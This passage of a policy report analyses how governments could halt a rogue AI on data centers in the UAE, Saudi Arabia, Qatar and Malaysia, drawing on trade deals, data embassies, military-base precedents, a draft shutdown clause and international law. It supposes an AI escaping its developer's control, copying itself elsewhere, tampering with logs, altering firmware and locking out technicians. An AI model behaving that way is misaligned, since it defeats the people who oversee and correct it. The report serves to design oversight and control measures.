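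Who could order a shutdown in Qatar depends partly on whether American companies own the data centers or only operate them. Morningstar reported that 200,000 of the chips would go to data centers owned by American companies, but Commerce describes the sites in the announcement as "operated by U.S. companies." An American operator can stop its customers' jobs if the U.S. government orders it to. But if a Qatari company owns the building and the chips, it could bring in another operator and restart the site.

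Governments in the region signed more documents the same month. Qatar and the United States signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI and critical minerals, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported closer US cooperation with Israel, the UAE and Qatar. The texts do not appear to be public.

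Pax Silica is a wider initiative, led by the US State Department, to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. The first countries signed its declaration in December 2025. Qatar joined on January 12, 2026, and Qatar News Agency's *Qatar, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration to Strengthen Cooperation in Advanced Technologies* lists its aims as reliable supply chains, protection of critical resources and closer work on chips and cloud infrastructure. Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* reported that the UAE took part in a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June. The initiative's aims concern getting chips made and delivered safely, but the group could still be useful for a cutoff because its members could adopt one standard shutdown clause instead of negotiating a new one for every host.

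### What Malaysia agreed to

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the US–Malaysia trade deal in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. Its main text, published by the American Presidency Project as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), has articles on cheese names, nuclear fuel and shipbuilding, but none on data centers or shutting them down.

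The most relevant provision, Article 5.2, requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them. If BIS ever banned the use of American chips to run a rogue AI, Washington could argue that Malaysia had to adopt the same ban. Malaysia could reply that "in force" means in force when it signed. Even if Washington won that argument, Malaysia would have to act "through its domestic regulatory process," which could take months.

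Under the agreement, Malaysia must also "endeavor" to work with the United States on cybersecurity, which may include exchanging information on threats. This provides a basis for passing on a warning. Malaysia must allow cross-border data transfers for business and avoid discriminating against American digital services, and an American company might cite these two duties if Malaysia disconnected the company's site in Johor. The company would probably lose, because a footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, and Article 7.1 recognizes each country's right to protect its essential security.

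The remedies are also far too slow for an emergency. If one country thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can take action under its own law, normally after consultations. The United States would probably use tariffs. Ending the agreement takes 180 days.

The agreement does not appear to be in force. It takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have finished their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In July 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still promising to assess the deal and consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The two sides are now arguing about tariffs. The United States has proposed up to 18% on top of an existing 10%, and Johari told parliament on December 1 that the agreement promised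 a maximum of 19%, Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reported. Talks will run into early 2027, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The governments could use the talks to add a shutdown clause, since the agreement lets either side request changes.

### Data embassies

A host can also agree to give up some of its power over a site. In a data embassy, the host lets another state's law or immunity cover all or part of a data center. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, wanted a copy of its essential data abroad in case an attack destroyed the servers at home. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, and Monaco opened a data embassy there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

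The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 gives ordinary embassies immunity, but it was not written with server rooms in mind. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test in court whether that immunity covers them, so it negotiated a separate agreement. *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill considered by Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, contains the agreement's full text.

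If an AI system went rogue on the Estonian servers, Luxembourg's police could not normally enter to stop it without Estonia's approval. But the agreement presumes approval in "fire or other emergencies" that need immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Luxembourg could reasonably argue that a rogue AI qualifies, because the wording does not limit the danger to the room. This exception makes the data embassy easier to enter than a real embassy, since the 1961 convention has no exception for fires.

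Cutting the network would be legally harder. Article 6 forbids "any restriction of any kind" on the site's communications and has no emergency exception. This is a problem with a rogue AI, because the network needs to be cut first. No article directly covers the power supply. Luxembourg could cut the power without entering the protected rooms by opening a breaker outside them, although Estonia might object that Luxembourg had promised to provide the premises "in full working condition."

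Luxembourg could not get a court to order the equipment's seizure, because the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. A dispute that the two governments could not settle would go to three arbitrators, and the governments would have two months just to appoint the first two. Luxembourg can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice. Its best legal argument might rest on Article 7, which forbids using the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose of hosting Estonian data and systems.

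Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated Estonia's authority over the site when he described it to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction." Luxembourg's law still fills gaps in the agreement, and the government told parliament that the data center is not legally an embassy and that nobody who works there gets personal immunity. Luxembourg could stop an Estonian technician from restarting the servers by arresting the technician outside the protected rooms.

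The same immunity is very useful to the guest state. If the United States had a data embassy in Riyadh on Estonia's terms, American technicians would have a right to enter and turn off the machines, and no Saudi court could seize the servers or put an administrator in charge of them, as French judges did with Fruehauf's subsidiary. Saudi Arabia would have consented in advance to an American shutdown on its soil. But if the Americans were slow, or the AI had locked them out, Saudi officials would have to decide whether the emergency exception allowed them to enter.

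Saudi Arabia has considered offering such arrangements on a much larger scale. Its technology regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three types of site:

- a private hub, which a foreign government would use for itself under an agreement with the kingdom;
- an extended hub, which a company would operate under a foreign state's law, again with an agreement between the two governments;
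- a virtual hub, where a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

The virtual hub is the most relevant to a cutoff because courts in the approved foreign state could make orders about the customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. An American court might then get a Saudi company to act without the two governments negotiating first. But the draft mainly covers protecting and disclosing data, and a judge might not treat an order to stop a running model as an order about data. For private and extended hubs, the agreement with each guest government would have to settle when Saudi police could enter. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have passed the law by early December 2026.

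### Lessons from shared military sites

Governments have shared control of dangerous installations for decades, most often at American military bases abroad. Their experience suggests that the host government keeps considerable practical power, whatever agreements it has signed.

In July 1975 Turkey suspended operations at most American installations on its territory because Congress had refused to lift an arms embargo. The sites, which included listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests, stayed closed for about three years, until Congress agreed to lift the embargo. In July 2005 Uzbekistan gave the United States formal notice to leave the Karshi-Khanabad air base within 180 days, and American forces left in under four months.

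After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey closed the airspace around Incirlik air base and cut off the base's outside electricity. American flights resumed within days, but the grid power stayed off for about a week, and the base ran on generators. A data center with enough fuel could also run on generators during a similar cutoff.

The dual-key system comes from a different kind of agreement, under which Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles between 1959 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept control of the warheads. To launch an armed missile, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key, so either government could prevent a launch by not turning its key.

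Britain had no physical key for the American cruise missiles that arrived at Greenham Common in 1983 and relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision." Critics doubted that this would give Britain a real veto in a crisis. If a host and a home government only promised to consult each other before restarting a rogue AI's servers, their agreement would be open to the same doubt.

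The Thor arrangement required both countries to agree to a launch, which was the dangerous act. With a rogue AI, the danger is that it continues to compute, so the site should need permission from both governments to run during an emergency, as with a chip license that both must sign. Either government should be able to withdraw its permission.

### What a workable clause would contain

Governments could add a shutdown clause of a page or two to one of the existing deals. The terms below are one possible version, and the times are starting points for negotiation.

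| Element | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that a system on the site is beyond its developer's control and could cause serious harm, even if it has not yet caused any |
| Evidence | A short signed notice that identifies the site, the servers or accounts if known, and what the sender observed; secret sources can stay secret |
| Who decides | A duty officer in each government, on call day and night; either can order a 72-hour pause alone |
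| Deadline | Outside network links off within 30 minutes of the order, and all power to the servers off within four hours |
| Sequence | Network, then grid supply, generators and batteries; staff then seal the storage drives |
| Confirmation | Inspectors from both countries measure the power reaching the servers and stay on site |
| Compensation | The government that ordered the pause pays the site's fixed costs, up to a limit, if its warning was wrong; the developer pays if it was right |
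| Restart | Other work can resume once inspectors have cleared the machines; the suspect model runs again only if both governments agree |

The low standard of evidence is the most debatable part. Governments often want proof before they shut down a multibillion-dollar site, and a rogue AI or a hostile state might forge a warning to cause a costly interruption. But early signs of a loss of control will probably be ambiguous, and a system that can tamper with logs may destroy the best evidence. It makes more sense to verify the sender rigorously than to require strong proof of the danger. Duty officers could confirm an order by voice on a separate line, using codes they had exchanged in person.

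A short pause also limits the damage from a mistake. If each government used its power once a year, the site would lose six days, less than 2% of its running time. The clause should prevent either government from ordering a second pause on the same evidence. Otherwise, a government could keep a site closed indefinitely in a trade dispute. A government that wanted to extend a pause without the other's consent would have to persuade a panel with one expert from each country and a neutral chair. The governments would need to appoint the panel in advance, because even the first step of the Estonian arbitration procedure could take two months.

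Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A shutdown clause could follow this precedent by requiring the operator to carry out a valid order even if the other government has not replied. But the convention's timetable would be much too slow for a shutdown, because a government can keep inspectors away from the disputed site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

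Compensation for a pause may be cheaper than it sounds. If the owners of Stargate UAE spread its projected $37.9 billion cost over five years, an idle day wastes about $21 million and a 72-hour pause about $62 million. For the first two buildings alone, the pause would cost roughly $8 million. Customers would lose more than that, so the limit on compensation would be difficult to negotiate. There should still be one, so that fear of an unlimited bill doesn't keep a government from reporting a real danger.

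The rule on restarting treats the chips and the model separately. A host such as the UAE has a strong interest in using its hardware again, and could do so once inspectors had replaced or wiped the drives and checked the firmware, the low-level software that a rogue AI might have altered. The original drives would stay in a sealed room with two locks, one for each government, so that either could block the suspect model from being restarted but could not keep the data center shut permanently.

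Two additions would make the clause much more reliable. Each country should promise not to prosecute anyone who carries out a valid order in good faith, which would protect engineers in Abu Dhabi from possible arrest. The governments should also rehearse a shutdown, ideally on part of the site before it opens and then once a year. Without practice, duty officers would be looking for phone numbers and electrical drawings during the emergency. The host would also have to be willing to honor the clause.

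### Treaty proposals for a wider halt

Some researchers have proposed much broader agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Members would have to keep any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

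The draft would make training runs illegal based on their size, which is easier to define than a loss of control, so it does not depend on anyone noticing that a particular system has gone wrong. Inspectors would already know where the large clusters were and would not have to search for them in a crisis. The shutdown clause, by contrast, applies only after a warning and does not restrict normal operations.

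Inspectors would have to watch a large site constantly rather than visit weekly. At 40% of their chips' rated speed, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE could do 10^24 operations in less than three hours. At the other extreme, a model that fits on one server with eight H100s could run below the 16-chip threshold, so the treaty's chip registry might miss an escaped copy in a rented shop in Johor.

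MIRI's proposal also needs agreement between the two countries that trust each other least on AI, while the UAE and the United States could adopt a shutdown clause between themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, suggests a middle course in which governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work, and decide separately when to use it. Tested shutdown clauses covering the largest overseas sites would be a good start on building that off switch.

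### The US–China incident channel

China matters to overseas sites too, because Chinese companies rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia. If a Chinese company's model went rogue in Johor, the Chinese government could order the company to stop it while Malaysia cut the power. The US government might notice the problem first and would need a quick way to tell the Chinese government.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, who answers the calls or how quickly they have to respond. There is no public evidence that the channel covers requests to stop a system. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump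 said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorized act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. If the channel came with a similar promise about AI, Beijing would have to respond to a call from Washington about the model in Johor by ordering the Chinese company to shut it down, wherever the company was running it.

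## Why a host government would agree, delay or refuse

A host government's help makes almost any cutoff faster and more reliable. But the minister who receives the request has to accept large, immediate losses to avoid harm that may never come, usually based on evidence that another government collected.

### What a host stands to lose and gain

A 1 GW site might use 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, including cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power company would lose $3 million in sales for each day of a shutdown. The chip owner would lose several times as much, because chips go out of date within a few years whether or not they run. A state that owns the chips bears both losses, while a state that hosts a foreign company's chips mainly loses power sales, taxes and goodwill.

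A shutdown would also stop local services running on the same machines. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi* describes the Abu Dhabi site as a national platform for energy and other sectors. OpenAI also planned to offer an enhanced ChatGPT free across the country, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. If a hospital used the site to read scans, cutting the power to stop a rogue AI would interrupt that work. The host could prevent this by requiring essential services to keep a backup elsewhere.

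The effect on investors is harder to predict. A company choosing between Johor and Jakarta might avoid a government that had cut off a data center customer at Washington's request, but it might also avoid one that had ignored a warning and let a rogue AI damage other companies. A host would probably lose little goodwill over a short shutdown if it had published its rules beforehand and the warning proved correct.

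A host that depends on the requesting country for its defense has more reason to agree. Brookings' *the national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and that Iranian state media then claimed the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. Hosting American computing power can therefore make a country a target and increase its need for American air defenses, so refusing an urgent American request would be risky.

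The main benefit of a cutoff is avoiding the harm a rogue AI could do. The host may be more exposed to that harm than its size suggests. The Gulf states, for example, get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, so a cyberattack on those plants could become an emergency within days. But a rogue AI in Abu Dhabi could just as easily do most of its damage in Europe or India, and the Emirati government would bear the losses from a shutdown that mostly benefited other countries.

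### A simple decision rule

A short formula makes this trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true and *e* the chance that a cutoff would then prevent the harm. *L* is the host's share of the harm, *C* is what the cutoff costs the host, and *T* is any compensation it receives. A cutoff avoids an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L* and costs *C* − *T*. The host comes out ahead when

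*p* > (*C* − *T*) / (*e* × *L*)

For example, a one-week shutdown of the finished Stargate UAE would cost about $145 million if Epoch AI's projected cost of $37.9 billion is spread over five years. If a real emergency would do $10 billion of harm to the UAE and a cutoff has an even chance of preventing it, the cutoff would avoid $5 billion of expected harm when the alarm is real. The UAE should therefore agree if it thinks the chance that the alarm is real is above about 2.9% ($145 million divided by $5 billion).

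| Assumptions | Chance of a true alarm needed to act |
|---|---|
| One week, no compensation | 2.9% |
| One week, with $100 million in compensation | 0.9% |
| 72-hour pause instead of a week | 1.2% |
| Lost services and investment raise the cost to $1 billion | 20% |
| Copies have probably escaped, so the cutoff has only a 5% chance of working | 29% |
| The decision-maker counts the whole world's loss of $2 trillion | 0.015% |

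The last line of the table shows why a host might refuse a shutdown that the rest of the world would want. The UAE produces about half a percent of the world's economic output. If the harm fell on countries in proportion to their economies, a $10 billion loss for the UAE would be part of a $2 trillion loss for the world. Counting the worldwide loss lowers the probability of harm at which a shutdown is worthwhile from 2.9% to about one in 7,000. Between those two probabilities, a shutdown would benefit the world as a whole but leave the UAE worse off.

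Compensation can close this gap cheaply. If the chance of a true alarm is 1%, the UAE would need about $95 million to break even, while the world's expected benefit would be $10 billion. But the payment should stay below the host's cost, because a host that profited from each shutdown would have a reason to welcome false alarms.

A government can also wait for better evidence, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose UAE officials put the chance of a true alarm at 10% and could learn the truth within a day. Waiting would save the UAE about $131 million on average by avoiding a shutdown over a false alarm. But if the AI spent the day copying itself elsewhere, the cutoff would be less likely to work, and each percentage point drop in its chance of success would cost the UAE $10 million on average. Waiting therefore makes sense only if that chance falls by less than about 13 points, from 50%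 to somewhere above 37%.

A rogue AI with a fast connection could use up that margin in minutes. A government that wants more time should cut the site's outside links at once and investigate while the chips keep running. Local services would stop, but staff could restore the links quickly if the alarm was false.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula has no separate term for distrust of the government making the request, but *p* can include some of it. Suppose Malaysian officials expect nine honest mistakes for every true American warning, so the chance that an alarm is true is 10%. If they also expect 40 pretexts for hurting Chinese companies for every true warning, the chance falls to 2%, and a shutdown no longer meets the 2.9% threshold. Evidence that a host can check for itself would therefore help more than a more forceful warning.

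Distrust can also make it harder for a government to agree. A government that agrees once may expect more requests, and opponents at home may accuse it of taking orders from abroad. A request from several countries, or from the AI's own developer, would reduce both problems.

The estimate of harm, *L*, is even less certain than the estimate of *p*. If officials thought a rogue AI could destroy their country, *L* would be so large that almost any anonymous tip would justify a shutdown. No government could run a power grid that way, so officials would need a minimum standard of evidence in addition to the formula.

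Officials also face personal risks that differ from the country's. An official who wrongly shuts down a $38 billion flagship project will probably get the blame within hours, while one who waits for another report can usually defend that decision, even if it was a bad one. A rule agreed in advance would help because the duty officer could follow it instead of risking their career on their own judgment.

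### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The three host governments would bear different shares of the cost and have very different relations with the United States and China.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would bear most of the cost of idle chips | G42, if it owns them | Humain, and through it the state's sovereign wealth fund, PIF | Mainly private companies, many of them foreign |
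| Defense ties with the United States | Has long hosted US forces at Al Dhafra air base; a "major defense partner" since 2024 | Signed a defense agreement in November 2025, when President Trump also announced major non-NATO ally status | No alliance; joint exercises and a 2025 defense memorandum |
| Ties with China | Major trading partner; G42 has removed Chinese equipment | Largest trading partner and a major oil customer | Largest trading partner and an important source of data center customers |
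| Most likely response to a credible American request | Quick agreement, probably in private | Agreement if the crown prince is convinced; bargaining over the cost | Questions about evidence and law first |

The UAE has become closer to Washington this year. Reuters reported that the July rule that freed G42 from chip licenses also made it easier to export military equipment and satellites to the UAE, which plays a growing part in American strategy toward Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). Washington would have much that it could offer in return for a shutdown or withhold if the UAE refused.

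The closest precedent is the UAE's decision to stop construction at a site in Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, after American officials told it in 2021 that China appeared to be building a secret military facility there. Anwar Gargash, a presidential adviser, said that his government had taken the American concerns into account but still did not think the facility was military. The UAE was therefore willing to stop a foreign project on evidence it did not accept. Leaked American intelligence documents later suggested that construction had resumed by December 2022. Someone could likewise secretly restart a rogue AI's servers after inspectors had left.

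The UAE has also refused American conditions. In December 2021, it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, citing, among other reasons, restrictions on how it could use them. It may likewise be more willing to agree to a particular shutdown than to give Washington a permanent right to order one.

The owners' interests might tempt UAE officials to try a quiet repair before shutting anything down. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with a stake in OpenAI. A shutdown could cost him money as a chip owner, an investor in the tenant and a member of the ruling family whose flagship project had failed. But the owners and officials would lose much more if the AI caused a disaster.

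Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund would lose money if a Humain site sat idle, both directly and through its stakes in utility and telecom companies. The kingdom has resisted American requests that threatened its income. In October 2022, Washington asked it to delay a planned cut in oil production by a month. Saudi Arabia refused, and its foreign ministry said a delay would have had negative economic consequences. President Biden said there would be consequences for the kingdom, but few followed.

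Saudi officials have been more flexible about Chinese technology than about oil. In 2024 the chief executive of Alat, a PIF technology company, said the company would divest from China if the United States asked. Chips were probably worth more to Alat than its Chinese partnerships, whereas the oil cut was worth a great deal to the whole kingdom. A one-week shutdown is a much smaller loss than a change in oil policy. If Humain's losses were the main obstacle, compensation would probably remove it.

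China could still influence the UAE and Saudi Arabia, especially if a Chinese company was the tenant. But it would have little reason to defend a rogue AI that also threatened China. The decision would be harder if Beijing claimed the United States had invented the warning. Both Gulf governments would then have to offend either China or the United States, and they depend far more on the United States for their defense.

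### How Malaysia responded to American chip controls

Malaysia is a recent example of how a host responds to outside pressure on its data centers. After the United States issued its November 2026 chip rule, the Malaysian government cooperated on narrow points, asked for evidence and resisted broader demands.

Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment the country approved. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit. China and Singapore each contributed around 38 billion.

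Investors reacted before the rule took effect. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, particularly about projects that relied on Chinese customers, but had not fled. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry already faced questions over its financing and returns.

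On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, advised operators to comply with US AI chip rules. He also wanted the United States to explain how the rule would apply to services for third parties. He asked for names and shipping documents before acting on claims that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, saying "We cannot simply accuse," according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

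The United States blacklisted the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms on November 24. The same day, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it would advise every data center operator not to host, rent space to or serve them. The New York Times had reported that one of the firms, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

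The ministry also found that one of the three firms Washington had listed as being in Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, was an Indonesian company, and the government had no record of it having a data center in Malaysia. A similar mistake in a warning about a rogue AI could waste the first hour and make officials doubt the rest of the message.

A week later Johari complained that Malaysia could not enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A host that does not know who has the chips would also struggle to find a rogue AI, so a shared register of who has them would help with both problems.

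Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim resisted more openly, telling parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to block companies from China or elsewhere, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the main condition as a requirement that chips made by American companies in Malaysia be exported only to the United States. The published rule instead concerns who can receive advanced AI chips or rent computing power. Either he was referring to another part of the negotiations or the two governments were discussing different things.

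In an interview published on November 24, Anwar also said that foreign investors who wanted government help to protect their supply chains should provide financing. "You want our help? Yes. You pay," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He was not talking about shutdowns, but the remark suggests that he would consider an offer of compensation. In the same interview, he said he generally found Beijing easier to deal with than Washington, though he denied favoring either.

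As of December 6, the two sides were still negotiating. Anwar had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect tens of thousands of workers. He also hoped that Southeast Asian countries would adopt a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

These events suggest that Malaysia would act much faster on a specific request than on a general demand. But advising operators to avoid seven companies is far easier than ordering a working campus to shut down, and operators may not follow the advice. The chip dispute also gives Malaysia little reason to hurry, because the harm Washington fears is faster Chinese progress in AI. A rogue AI in Johor could hurt Malaysians directly, so the government would have much stronger reasons to act if it believed the warning. It could do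 so without accepting any American authority over its territory.

If the tenant were Chinese, China might be the best country to deliver the warning. A host government would find it hard to dismiss a joint warning from China and the United States as a move in their trade dispute.

### When the host threatens the cutoff

A host government with the power to shut down AI data centers can threaten to use it even when the AI is safe. Brookings warns that host states may gain "structural leverage" over American decisions if much of America's AI infrastructure moves overseas, because moving it back would be slow and expensive. They could use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The most direct way would be to threaten to cut the power, though Brookings does not specifically describe that threat.

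Suppose the United States delayed a weapons sale to a Gulf state where OpenAI ran half of its services. The host could disconnect the site on the pretext of an urgent safety inspection and keep it offline until the sale went ahead. It might also claim to have found a rogue AI. OpenAI could not easily move those services, since few companies have that much spare computing power, and American users would complain within minutes.

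A host's threat to shut down a data center would have less force if the site held only 5% of OpenAI's capacity. A shutdown would cost the host money if a state-backed company owned the chips, and future tenants would probably go elsewhere. These losses make a long shutdown unlikely, but the host could still order a short one or imply a threat. Turkey closed American bases in 1975 despite the damage to its relations with Washington.

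Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* discusses the risk that countries with little AI of their own could lose access to it because they depend on foreign suppliers. It proposes agreements that would guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cutoff, and notes that these do not yet exist.

Both sides therefore need a narrow emergency power, such as the 72-hour pause, that neither can use as a bargaining tool. Countries can also host each other's computing, so that each would have something to lose if it misused a cutoff. According to Just Security, France and the UAE agreed in February 2025 on a framework for a 1 GW data center in France for the UAE and virtual data embassies in both countries.

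Tenants can protect themselves by keeping enough spare capacity at home to run their most important services. This would weaken a host's threat to shut down the foreign site and make a real emergency less disruptive, because customers could move to the spare servers while inspectors checked the site. The spare servers would need separate credentials, or a rogue AI might move there too.

### Claims for compensation

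A host government that shuts down a foreign company's data center may later have to pay the company compensation. Many countries have investment treaties that let a foreign investor take the host state to international arbitration. Investors usually claim that the state took their investment without compensation or treated it unfairly.

The United States does not appear to have an investment protection treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Malaysia. But Japan's treaty with the UAE has been in force since 2020 and might protect SoftBank if it invested in Stargate UAE. An American company might also use a British treaty by investing through a British subsidiary, although some treaties exclude shell companies.

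A one-week shutdown would probably not count as a taking, because tribunals usually look for a severe and lasting loss. In a case against Egypt, a tribunal found that a state company's seizure of two hotels for nearly a year was a taking. If a host kept or destroyed the chips, the owner would have a much stronger claim. Even then, the host could argue that it was using its ordinary power to protect the public, and it may not owe compensation if it acted in good faith and without discrimination.

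The investor could also argue that the host used more force than it needed. In 1987 Sri Lankan security forces destroyed a shrimp farm, partly owned by a Hong Kong company, during an operation against rebels. A tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 because it should first have tried peaceful steps, such as getting suspected staff removed from the farm. A data center owner could ask why the government cut power to the whole campus when it could have isolated one hall. The government would have a good answer if it had evidence that the AI controlled the management software.

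Some treaties have a security exception, which permits measures to protect a state's essential security interests. The Trans-Pacific trade pact that includes Malaysia lets a government take measures that "it considers necessary," so a tribunal has little room to question that judgment. Other treaties require the measures to be necessary in fact, and many older ones have no security exception.

Tribunals' rulings on security defenses can be hard to predict. In 2011 India canceled a contract that gave Devas, a company with foreign investors, the use of capacity on two satellites. India argued that it needed the radio spectrum for its armed forces and other public purposes. One tribunal accepted the security defense for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for the rest. Another, hearing Deutsche Telekom's claim under a different treaty, rejected the defense entirely. A host that shut down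 a data center to stop a rogue AI would have a stronger case if it recorded the evidence at the time and allowed the site to reopen once it was safe.

If the treaty has no exception, a state can plead necessity under general international law. It must show that it faced a grave and imminent danger, that the cutoff was the only way to avoid that danger, and that it had not contributed to the situation. A government that had ignored earlier safety warnings might fail the last condition. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation.

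A shutdown could also lead to contract claims. The data center's owner could sue a state-owned utility for stopping its supply, or a tenant could sue the operator for lost service. Many contracts excuse a company that obeys a government order, but the owner may argue that a utility and the ministry that controls it should not be able to use each other as an excuse.

These claims could change the host's calculation, though probably not by much. Suppose a foreign company owned a 1 GW site in Johor that cost as much as Stargate UAE. A week's shutdown would cost Malaysia about $21 million in power sales. A 20% chance of paying for the idle chips would add an expected cost of $29 million. Under the earlier assumptions about harm and success, the threshold for acting would rise from about 0.4% to 1%. Arbitration usually takes years, so fear of a lawsuit would be a poor reason to wait during an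 emergency, but a reluctant official could still cite it.

Host governments could remove much of the uncertainty by putting emergency shutdown terms in each new site's license, lease and power contract. Investors could then price in the risk before buying chips.

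## Acting without the host government's consent

If a host government refuses to stop a rogue AI, or nobody there answers in time, another government could hack, sabotage or bomb the data center. International law forbids almost all of these actions, and its exceptions are hard to apply to a rogue AI. Force is also a poor way to stop an AI. Iranian drones disabled several Amazon data centers in the Gulf for more than six months in 2026, but many of their services were working again elsewhere within days.

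### The legal bar

Foreign officials need a state's consent to act on its territory. States also may not coerce one another over matters each is free to decide for itself, such as industrial policy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained this principle of non-intervention in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also bans the threat or use of force against another state.

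Bombing a data center in Abu Dhabi would clearly violate the host's sovereignty and the ban on force. A remote hack is harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual, an influential 2013 study of cyber operations, treats the Stuxnet malware as a use of force because it physically damaged Iranian centrifuges. A hack that only switched servers off would probably not count as force unless it had very serious effects. Governments disagree about whether it would still violate the host's sovereignty. France and Germany treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law has no such rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention.

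These rules do not normally prevent OpenAI from ending its own jobs in Abu Dhabi on the US government's orders, because the company is using access it already has.

The clearest lawful way to override a host government is through the UN Security Council, which can order a state to act or authorize others to use force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council can move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990, but took almost four more months to authorize force.

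### The host's duty to other states

A host also has duties to other countries. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 men died. The ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because it watched the channel closely, and should have warned the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States."

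This duty depends on what the host knows. If an AI in Abu Dhabi were attacking German hospitals, the UAE might not know until Germany sent evidence. After that, ignoring the attacks could breach the duty. A detailed warning is therefore useful even if the sender expects the host to refuse to act. But the host only has to take reasonable steps, so if it tried to stop the AI and failed, it would probably have met its duty.

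*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument that states have duties under human rights law to protect life from AI risks. The same law also limits the force an intervening state may use. Outside armed conflict, police may normally use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, which would be hard to show if a raid or a bomb killed data center technicians.

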